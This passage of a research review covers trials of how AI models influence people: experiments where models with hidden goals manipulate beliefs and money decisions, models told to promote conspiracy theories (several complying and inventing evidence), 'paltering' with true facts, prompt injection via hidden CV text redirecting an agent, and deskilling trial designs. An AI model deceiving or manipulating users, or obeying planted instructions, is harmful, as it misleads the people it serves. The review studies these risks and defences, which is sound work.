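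The distinction matters for trials because models can be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. In earlier work that Akbulut and colleagues cite, the amount of factual detail in a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalization or the model's size did. People who move towards a model's goal may therefore have been responding to good arguments, and researchers need several comparisons to find out.

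| Arm | Compared with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Model that argues openly and honestly for one side | Neutral model | Effect of legitimate persuasion |
| Model that uses manipulative tactics for the same side | Open and honest model | Extra effect of manipulation |
| Manipulative model with a safeguard | Manipulative model without it | Protection from the safeguard |
| Open and honest model with a safeguard | Open and honest model without it | Good arguments lost to the safeguard |

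The last row matters because a warning that protected people from manipulation might also stop DebunkBot from talking anyone out of a false theory.

### A hidden goal in three subjects and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people on the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. They covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each arm:

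- **Manipulative:** participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Goal only:** the model had a hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Cards:** participants read six short cards that favoured one side, and had no model.

In the policy experiments, the goal was to make people support or oppose a policy. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake another $1 on their chosen mix. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could consult an adviser or spend part of their bonus on a trial supply.

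The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and nobody invested any money. Participants learned this only at the end, so their choices show what people do when they believe a few dollars are at stake.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with the manipulative arm first in each cell and the goal-only arm second. An odds ratio is in bold if its 95% confidence interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

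| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | **1.46**, **1.39** | **4.76**, **3.53** | 1.04, **0.73** |
| Belief flipped | **2.10**, **1.83** | **3.44**, **3.05** | **1.42**, 0.79 |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | **1.34**, **1.25** | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25, 1.25 | **1.52**, **1.38** | 1.16, 1.02 |

In finance, the manipulative model strengthened the belief of 49% of the people who could show this change, compared with 17% for the cards, or about three times the share. The odds ratio of 4.76 is larger because it compares odds, which are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't.

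Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. For strengthened beliefs, this ranking appears from their counts to depend heavily on the cards.

| Share with a strengthened belief | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Manipulative | 56% | 49% | 59% |

The manipulative model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. Its odds ratio in health is close to 1 because the cards strengthened beliefs just as often. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and note that they presented the health cards as focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the stock analysts' views on the finance cards. The finance result is firmer for flipped beliefs, where the manipulative model also had its highest absolute rate, 65%.

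The manipulative model had smaller effects on what people did with money. In finance, 62% of people who talked to it staked some of the extra bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. People staked the bonus on their own final mix of funds, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence in their decision. In policy, 15% donated after talking to the manipulative model and 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

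Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, for example, their beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more likely to commit money. This analysis pooled all the arms, so it shows that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks in general. Testing whether they also differ in how easily a model manipulates them would require comparing the model's effect, relative to the cards, in each country.

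### How often a model manipulates, and how much it changes people

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. Another language model searched the policy conversations for these tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative model's replies and 8.8% of the goal-only model's. A goal alone can therefore produce some manipulation, even when the model is instructed not to deceive.

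More tactics didn't reliably mean more influence. In policy, the manipulative model used tactics at more than three times the rate of the goal-only model, but the two didn't differ significantly on any outcome. Across all three subjects, they differed on only three of 12 outcomes, all of them beliefs. The clearest difference was in health, where the manipulative model flipped 55% of opposing beliefs, compared with 41% for the goal-only model.

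People were less likely to change their minds if the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it blamed an out-group. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

The count of tactics is uncertain. The model that counted them matched expert labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set of borderline cases. A low count also doesn't guarantee that a model has little influence, though developers would like to rely on such counts because they can make them without recruiting participants.

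The comparison between the two arms with a model comes closest to separating manipulation from persuasion, but the goal-only model still hid its aim, so it did not meet the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion. An arm in which the model told participants it would argue for one side would show how much of its influence depends on hiding that aim.

### A neutral chatbot as the control

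One-sided cards can't show what people would have decided after talking to an honest assistant. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, included an honest assistant in their experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the emotional scenarios included self-blame and withdrawing from the problem.

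Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of a chatbot, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help them. The manipulative version had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants' preferences shifted.

| | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
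|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The neutral arm is essential because three of the four options were harmful, so someone who changed their mind at random would usually end up with a harmful one. The hidden incentive increased harmful shifts in purchases from 28.3% to 61.4%, or about 33 points. The paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% and 62.3%, an increase of about 26 points, which is still large.

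Adding psychological tactics made almost no difference to these rates, much as in the policy experiments at Google DeepMind. But each combination of chatbot and type of decision had only about 39 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may take more care with their own money and relationships.

Few participants objected to the manipulation. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden incentive found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% for the chatbot that also used tactics, so tactics may make manipulation easier to notice. These low rates fit Yin and Heng's warning that victims may feel entirely autonomous.

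### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

A model can also mislead people by changing how it explains an answer, without changing the answer itself. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether a good explanation can hide an error. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an answer and an explanation from a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations for both right and wrong answers varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and format, and participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

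When participants said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, with average trust of 4.53 and 4.59, a difference that chance could explain. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was higher for right answers (5.76) than for wrong ones (4.47).

The near-equality in the first case probably overstates how easily people are fooled. Participants gave their reason after judging the answer, so someone who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge and not been counted among those who relied on explanations. Across all questions, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. They distinguished the two well on easy questions, rating wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

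The most trusted styles resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. The ranking of individual combinations of features is less reliable, because the researchers tested 126 of them and some will have scored well by chance.

Fan and colleagues suggest having software check every citation and number before the user sees it, but they didn't test this or any other defence. They also measured trust without asking people to choose an answer, so the size of the effect on decisions is unknown.

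### Misleading people without instructions to do so

In the study of medical exam questions by Cheng and colleagues, some participants gave up a right answer even though nobody had given the models a hidden goal. The researchers describe this as rhetorical misalignment, in which a model's wording leads people to a worse decision than a rational person would reach from the same information.

In one example, a patient had a build-up of earwax but reported hearing well. According to the model's analysis, the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. A participant who had first answered correctly changed their answer and gave this possibility as the reason. Cheng and colleagues link the change to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain.

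When the model's answer was right, participants who had also started out right switched to a wrong answer in 5.6% of cases. They can't have been copying a wrong conclusion from the model. Something in the wording may have misled them, but they may also have misread the analysis or had second thoughts of their own.

The rate of harmful switches ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% of all answers with a small model based on Llama 3.1. It was 2.4% with GPT-5.1, which is only two or three answers, so the study can't rank the stronger models.

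To show that wording is the cause, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read the same facts in different words. Cheng and colleagues ran this test only on language models acting as the decision-maker. Their experiment with people varied the wording and content together, and every model improved participants' accuracy on balance.

### Instructing the model to tell the truth

The studies by Akbulut, Sabour, Fan and Cheng measured only how vulnerable people are. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested a safeguard. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

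The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with one change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The new instruction was to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker then rated the model's claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for it | Change in belief after arguing against it |
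|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The standard model, which had OpenAI's own safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories about as well as the model without them. The truthfulness instruction did better at protecting people from a misleading model without making them ignore a helpful one. It cut the increase in belief by almost two-thirds, and the model kept most of its ability to correct false beliefs.

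The researchers recruited the three groups separately, so the comparison between the standard and truthful versions isn't randomized. The people in the third experiment might have been harder to persuade, but then the arguments against the theories should also have become much less persuasive. Their effect fell by only about two points, compared with more than seven for the arguments in favour. A single trial that randomly assigned people to one version or the other would show whether the version caused the difference.

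Part of the benefit came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but didn't. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations with that goal, and the model often argued against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, about four of the seven points came from weaker arguments and three from the model's failure to promote the theory.

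The remaining effect shows that truthfulness is a limited safeguard. A model can select suggestive facts, leave out their context, and place them side by side so they imply something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time will miss it. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory.

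An instruction in the system prompt also can't protect against people who set up a chatbot to deceive, because they can delete it. Protection against them has to come from the model's training, and the fourth experiment suggests this is possible. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models and gave all the models permission to invent evidence.

| Model instructed to promote the theory | Followed the instruction | False claims | Change in belief |
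|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The researchers assigned the models at random, so differences between participants can't explain the gap. But the models differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which part of GPT-5.2's design was responsible. In the table, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and moved people at least as much, which is another reason not to infer a model's influence from the number of lies it tells.

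In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised that share by less than nine points, and chance could explain both increases. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Nobody published a post, so these results show only what people said they would do.

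### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

Costello and colleagues had a duty to correct the beliefs they had created, and they measured the effect. In the debriefing, they told participants that the model had misled them, and participants had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its level after the misleading conversation, ending 5.8 points below its level before that conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

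Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the harm, and participants did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start. A stricter comparison is with people in the first experiment who heard only the case against their theory. Their belief fell 12.1 points from its starting level, about six points more than among people whom the model misled and then corrected. Some of the false belief may therefore have survived the correction, although part of the gap may come from differences between the two conversations.

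Ethics required the researchers to correct every misled participant, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they could tell the researchers expected it. The researchers measured belief immediately after the correction, so the results don't show whether its effect lasts. They could test this by asking the same people again a month later, without withholding the correction from anyone.

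Outside a study, somebody would have to discover that a model had misled people, then find those people and find out what advice it had given them. A company with records of its users' conversations could do this, but it might take months, and by then some users would already have acted on the advice.

### Warnings and practice

If nobody has fixed the model, users have to notice the deception themselves. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people using HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates office work with AI agents. An agent is a model that can act for its user, such as by reading email or searching the web. Each participant worked through three of nine scenarios, and in each one an outsider had tampered with the agent. In a hiring task, for example, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates.

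Some participants saw one disclaimer at the start, others saw a reminder beside every reply, and a third group got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants noticed 8.6% of attacks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could say what was wrong, apparently 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert, though the paper labels these two figures inconsistently.

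The alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, 9.8% of people noticed the attack with the disclaimer and 50% with the alert. In a travel-booking task, 7.9% noticed it with the disclaimer and 15% with the alert. The percentages for the alert may be based on only about 20 people per scenario.

Several features of the design weaken the conclusion that interruptions work:

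- Every group saw some kind of warning, so the study can't show whether the disclaimer was better than nothing.
- The alert appeared only when something was suspicious. Its success assumes software that can already detect the attack, and people who have just seen an alert have an obvious reason to report something unusual.
- No scenario had a sound agent. Participants who had become suspicious of everything would have scored as well as those who could recognize an attack.
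- The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes it hard to tell whether the results compare the groups as the researchers assigned them.

People can also notice something odd and still act on it. Warnings could make matters worse. Li and colleagues report that people who missed the attack often ended up trusting the agent more, especially after the stronger warnings, and that some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

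The researchers also propose that people learn by experiencing attacks in a safe setting, as pilots do in a flight simulator. Over 90% of those who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But the researchers didn't test them again, and people who notice attacks may already be more careful than others. Participants who had said beforehand that they often check AI output noticed 8.3% of attacks, and those who said they check less often noticed 8.2%. This suggests that what people say about their vigilance doesn't predict whether they catch an attack, so their promises to be more careful are weak evidence that practice works.

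A better test would randomly assign half the participants to practise on simulated attacks. Weeks later, all participants would do new tasks, some with a compromised agent and some with a sound one, and the researchers would record whether participants acted on the agent's advice. The tasks with a sound agent would show whether practice had taught people to recognize an attack or had only made them distrust agents in general.

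## How can a trial separate first use, habituation and lost skill?

Most of the trials described so far lasted a single session, so they measured how people respond to a model they have just started using for the task. After a month of daily use, people may handle its advice differently, and they may also become better or worse at the task without it. A longer trial can measure both changes, but only if it includes the right comparison groups.

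Each comparison has its own estimand, the exact quantity researchers want to estimate, which they define before they analyse the data. Wang and Baiocchi define four estimands for people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision with an algorithm's advice.

### Four groups and four effects

Suppose a trial runs for four weeks. In the last week, everyone answers equally difficult questions, and their accuracy depends on whether they have a model that week and whether they had one in earlier weeks.

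| | Alone in week four | Assisted in week four |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in weeks one to three | 70% | 82% |
| Assisted in weeks one to three | 63% | 78% |

Let *Y*(past, now) stand for accuracy, with 1 for assisted and 0 for alone. *Y*(1,0), for example, is the 63% scored by people who had the model until now and have just lost it. The four effects are:

- **Global effect:** τ = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = 78 − 70 = +8 points. This compares having the model for every decision with never having it.
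- **Immediate effect:** δ = *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) = 82 − 70 = +12 points. This is the effect of being assisted for the first time.
- **Habituation effect:** Δ = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) = 78 − 82 = −4 points. This compares being assisted after long use with being assisted for the first time at the same moment.
- **Skilling effect:** λ = *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) = 63 − 70 = −7 points. This compares the unaided performance of people who were assisted until now with that of people who never were.

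The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the accuracy of first-time users cancels out:

δ + Δ = [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = τ

In the example, 12 − 4 = 8. A one-session trial would find only the 12-point gain, and a month-long trial that compared constant users with non-users would find only the 8-point gain. Measuring the skilling effect requires a withdrawal test, which measures unaided performance after the model has been taken away.

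Now suppose a safeguard changes the last three accuracies to 79% for first-time users, 77% for people assisted throughout, and 69% for people who have just lost access to the model.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Global effect | +8 | +7 |
| Immediate effect | +12 | +9 |
| Habituation effect | −4 | −2 |
| Skilling effect | −7 | −1 |

In a one-session trial, this safeguard would seem to lower accuracy by three points and bring no benefit. After four weeks, it lowers assisted accuracy by one point but prevents a six-point loss in unaided accuracy. If every decision matters equally, the safeguard improves overall accuracy for anyone who has to work alone on more than one decision in seven. This threshold is only a rough guide, because people who often work alone also get more practice and may lose less skill.

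A negative skilling effect can mean that the model's users lost skill or only that they learned more slowly. If both groups scored 60% before the trial, the never-assisted group improved by ten points and the assisted group by three, so the model slowed learning. If both groups started at 70%, the assisted group got worse by seven points. Researchers need to test both groups at the start to tell which happened. The problem is more likely to be slower learning for a student and lost skill for an experienced doctor.

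### Why a benefit shrinks with use

The distinction between immediate and habituation effects comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019). One of its examples is a programme that mailed American households a monthly report on their energy use. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect was much smaller after a few more reports.

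A model's benefit can shrink for opposite reasons. Wang and Baiocchi point out that people may come to accept its advice uncritically, or may tire of it and ignore even good recommendations. Suppose people make 100 decisions, each with two options. The next table shows how many times they follow advice to choose the option they would not have chosen on their own.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Net gain |
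|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| Long use, with growing over-reliance | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| Long use, with growing neglect | 10 | 2 | +8 |

Both kinds of long use produce the same habituation effect of −4 points, but they need different remedies. Users who rely too much on the advice might benefit from training in how to question it. Those who have started to ignore it might benefit from seeing it only on the decisions where it is most likely to help.

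Researchers can distinguish over-reliance from neglect by recording what the model would have recommended to people who work alone. They then divide the gain in accuracy by the increase in agreement with the model. The ratio is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 for first use, 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2 for over-reliance and 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 for neglect. This calculation assumes that seeing the advice never makes people reject an answer they would have chosen without it. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, because the ratio doesn't show why people changed.

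A model can also make decisions worse at first but better once people have experience with it. If so, people probably need time to learn how to use it, and they should practise on realistic cases before they use it for real decisions.

Comparing the model's benefit in week one and week four for a single group of users isn't enough to measure habituation, because the benefit can change for other reasons. The questions may have become harder for the model, or people may have improved with practice and needed it less. Suppose the global effect was +15 points in week one, when everyone with the model was a first-time user, and +8 in week four. If first-time users in week four gain 12 points, then three of the seven points lost are due to these other changes and four are due to habituation.

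### The stepped double wedge design

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects at several points in time. It randomly assigns some people to have the model throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Medical researchers already use stepped wedge trials, which have staggered starts, and the second wedge adds staggered stops. The table shows a four-week version, with 1,000 people divided according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case estimation error.

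| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone | 178 |
| Start in week 2 | Alone | Model | Model | Model | 120 |
| Start in week 3 | Alone | Alone | Model | Model | 127 |
| Start in week 4 | Alone | Alone | Alone | Model | 145 |
| Stop in week 2 | Model | Alone | Alone | Alone | 85 |
| Stop in week 3 | Model | Model | Alone | Alone | 91 |
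| Stop in week 4 | Model | Model | Model | Alone | 105 |
| Always assisted | Model | Model | Model | Model | 149 |

Each start or stop provides a new comparison. In week four, the 145 people who are just starting show the immediate effect, and the 105 who have just stopped show the skilling effect. People who will start later count as never assisted until then, so the early comparisons use more of the sample. In week two, 795 of the 1,000 people contribute to the estimate of the global effect, compared with 327 in week four.

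The main drawback of the design is that its estimates are less precise. Suppose everyone answers ten questions a week, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If researchers only wanted the global effect, they could assign 500 people to use the model and 500 to work alone, and estimate the effect in week four to within about plus or minus three points. With the double wedge, that margin grows to about five points. The margin for the skilling effect is about six points, so the trial could only just detect a loss of seven points.

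Researchers who care only about week four can drop the groups that start or stop earlier. With 250 people in each of the remaining four groups, the margin for the skilling effect falls to about 4.4 points. The full design is worth the extra groups when timing matters, for example if a school needs to know whether unaided performance starts to decline after one week or three.

The design also assumes that people don't act on what they expect to happen later. Someone who knows they will lose the model next week might take notes or practise alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants had access to GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who practised fractions with an assistant knew from the start that they would be tested without it. The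 same model could affect people's skills differently when it is withdrawn unexpectedly, as in an outage, than when they know they will have to work without it, as when studying for an exam.

### Why randomizing single decisions gives biased answers

A cheaper option is to show each person the model's advice on a random selection of decisions. The judge in the bail trial described earlier saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design can give a misleading estimate of what would happen if the judge saw the score every time. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might disregard a score that is missing from half the cases. An earlier analysis of the trial found no evidence that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may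 have been too weak to find any.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three ways in which people might change with exposure:

- **Automation bias:** people follow the advice more often the more they have received.
- **Alert fatigue:** people follow the advice less often after seeing it fail.
- **Gradual calibration:** people learn to accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

The next table applies their formulas to a long trial that shows advice on half of all decisions. Each decision has two options, and the model is right 80% of the time. For automation bias, constant exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. For gradual calibration, it makes them 20 points more likely to follow correct advice and 20 points less likely to follow wrong advice. For alert fatigue, seeing only errors would make people 20 points less likely to follow the advice.

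| | Change in accuracy with advice on every decision | Change with advice on half of decisions | Error in the estimated global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | +12 | +6 | −6 |
| Alert fatigue | −2.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Gradual calibration | +20 | +10 | −10 |

In each row, people in the trial get only half the exposure they would get in ordinary use, so they show half the change. Automation bias raises accuracy in this example because the model is usually right, so the trial understates the model's benefit. The trial overstates that benefit in the case of alert fatigue.

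*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports initial evidence that people calibrate over a few rounds, adjusting their reliance on a model to match its accuracy. However, participants were told the right answers. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in practice, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know. A trial that gives more feedback than people normally get may therefore overstate how well they calibrate in ordinary use.

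These calculations assume that using the model has no effect on unaided skill. If it does, the unassisted decisions are a poor control, because the same people make them after having had help. In the four-week example, people with long experience of the model score 78% with it and 63% without it. The difference suggests a benefit of 15 points, almost twice the global effect of eight, because part of it only makes up for skill that people lost by using the model.

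Despite these biases, randomizing single decisions can be better in a small trial because it needs fewer people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect with less total error than randomizing single decisions only if the trial had enough people. It needed about 175 people when exposure changed behaviour by 20 points, 833 for a change of 10 points, and 3,678 for a change of 5 points. In simulations of alert fatigue, the double wedge usually did worse, and even in the most favourable case it needed more than 5,800 people to do better. Assigning each person to constant assistance or none also avoids the bias, and is more efficient than the double wedge if researchers only want to estimate the global effect. Whether to use the double wedge therefore depends on how much they want to know about habituation and skill.

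Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance from 2023 to mid-2026, all with participants who received assistance more than once. Only 51 of the trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect of assistance changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each, so many trials would have been too small for a double wedge. These counts are approximate because an AI tool screened the papers and extracted the data. One person then checked the extracted data and corrected 36 of the entries on repeated use.

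### When the model is a chatbot

Wang and Baiocchi limit their framework to people who make discrete decisions, with a single recommendation from an algorithm that doesn't change during the trial. A chatbot writes long answers that depend on what the user asks, and it may remember earlier conversations. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover language models, but argue that the same concepts apply.

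When participants write long answers, such as essays or treatment plans, researchers can score them each week and compare average scores across the same groups. However, the calculation that separates over-reliance from neglect doesn't work for long answers.

Habituation is harder to measure if the model also changes. If the model remembers its users, long-term users have one adapted to them and people who start in week four do not, so the habituation effect combines a change in the person with a change in the model. In *Tailored to you*, for example, after five days of conversations, people whose model had remembered earlier sessions seemed slightly more willing to accept its plausible suggestions than people in the control arm (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). To separate the two changes, researchers could clear the model's memory for a random half of the long-term users just before the test. They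 should also use the same version of the model throughout, because an update in week three would affect everyone who has the model.

### Making reasoning habits measurable

Accuracy in a withdrawal test can fall because people have forgotten a method or because they no longer make the effort to use it. To find out which, researchers need to measure reasoning habits through behaviour they can record.

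To measure checking, researchers can plant errors in a document and record how many claims people look up in an independent source. Asking the chatbot again shouldn't count, because some participants in Liu and colleagues' study did that and then accepted its defence of the error. After the chatbot is withdrawn, the document could come from a colleague or a website, which would show whether people have stopped checking in general. The document should also contain many correct claims, so that researchers can distinguish careful checking from general distrust.

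**Persistence** is how long people keep trying when a problem is hard. Time alone is an ambiguous measure, because people may finish quickly either because they are skilled or because they gave up. A clearer measure is whether people give up on unsolved problems when there is no penalty for skipping and no time limit.

Logs can show how much work someone did before asking for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied this with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, and found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Their skill development was more closely linked to how much they kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked. But weaker solvers may ask sooner and also learn less, so the link doesn't prove that trying first improves learning. Randomly requiring some people to try before they can ask would test that directly.

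Someone who has watched a model add two fractions may be able to copy the steps with different numbers. To test transfer to new problems, a trial can include a word problem that never mentions fractions, so that people have to recognize when to use the method. If a safeguard improves scores only on problems like the first, people have learned a procedure but may not recognize when to use it outside the study.

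A test given minutes after people lose access to the model may overstate the loss of skill if they are tired or still adjusting. It may also understate the loss if the model's explanations are fresh in their minds. A test several weeks later shows what they have retained, but by then some will have dropped out and others will have practised or gone back to using AI. It is best to give both tests, with different questions so that people can't rely on remembered answers. In the double wedge, people who stop using the model in week two also work alone in weeks three and four, so their scores can show whether they recover.

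*Designing Against Deskilling* assigned people to practise without AI, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant plus metacognitive feedback (feedback about their own thinking), a reward, or both as a safeguard. Everyone then took a test without AI and rated their confidence in each answer. Researchers can estimate a skilling effect for each of the other groups by comparing it with the group that practised without AI, and the confidence ratings can show whether people notice that they have learned less.

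### Paying people to stop

All these designs need people who work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. Proctors can watch for AI use in a laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), two proctors in each computer room used seating charts to record students who broke the rules. Nobody can supervise volunteers at home this way for a month. Most people who join a trial today will also have used a chatbot before, so "never assisted" means "not assisted during the trial". Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the comparison only shows the effect of a few more weeks of use, which may be small for someone who has used a chatbot for years.

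Researchers can instead recruit existing users and pay some of them to stop. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook, randomly assigning some users to deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated it knew less about the news but were less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

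Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to 625 American ChatGPT users. They assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The control group gave up AI for one day so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study. This makes uneven dropout less likely, and makes participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want.

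Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended. People who had abstained for longer also felt more competent and autonomous at that follow-up, though not when the abstention ended, so a study without the follow-up would have missed these effects. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and people who feel more competent may not perform better on a test.

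To study reasoning in this way, researchers would have to give both groups the same test without AI. In the four-week example, continuing users would score 63% alone. If people who had abstained for two weeks scored 68%, they would have regained five points. If the continuing users could use their model during the test, they would score 78% against the abstainers' 68%, and the gap would mostly show that the model helps. Even with both groups tested without AI, researchers couldn't tell whether 68% is a full recovery, because there is no group that never used AI.

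Abstention is also hard to enforce. Among those who completed the final survey of the main study, 81% of the 14-day group had fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The extension would also have missed any use of another company's chatbot on a phone. Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71.

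When a trial asks people to stop using a language model, it is safer to compare everyone as originally assigned than to exclude those who keep using it, because the people who can't stop may be those whose reasoning depends most on the model. This comparison does underestimate the effect of actually stopping. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a four-day diary study of 11 frequent users who agreed to give up language models, left out one person who didn't follow the protocol, which is reasonable in a study meant to describe what abstaining is like.

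Zhao's participants had also said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week. People who would refuse that offer may depend on AI more, and an abstention trial can't measure what stopping would do to them.

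## What happens to people's reasoning when the model is taken away?

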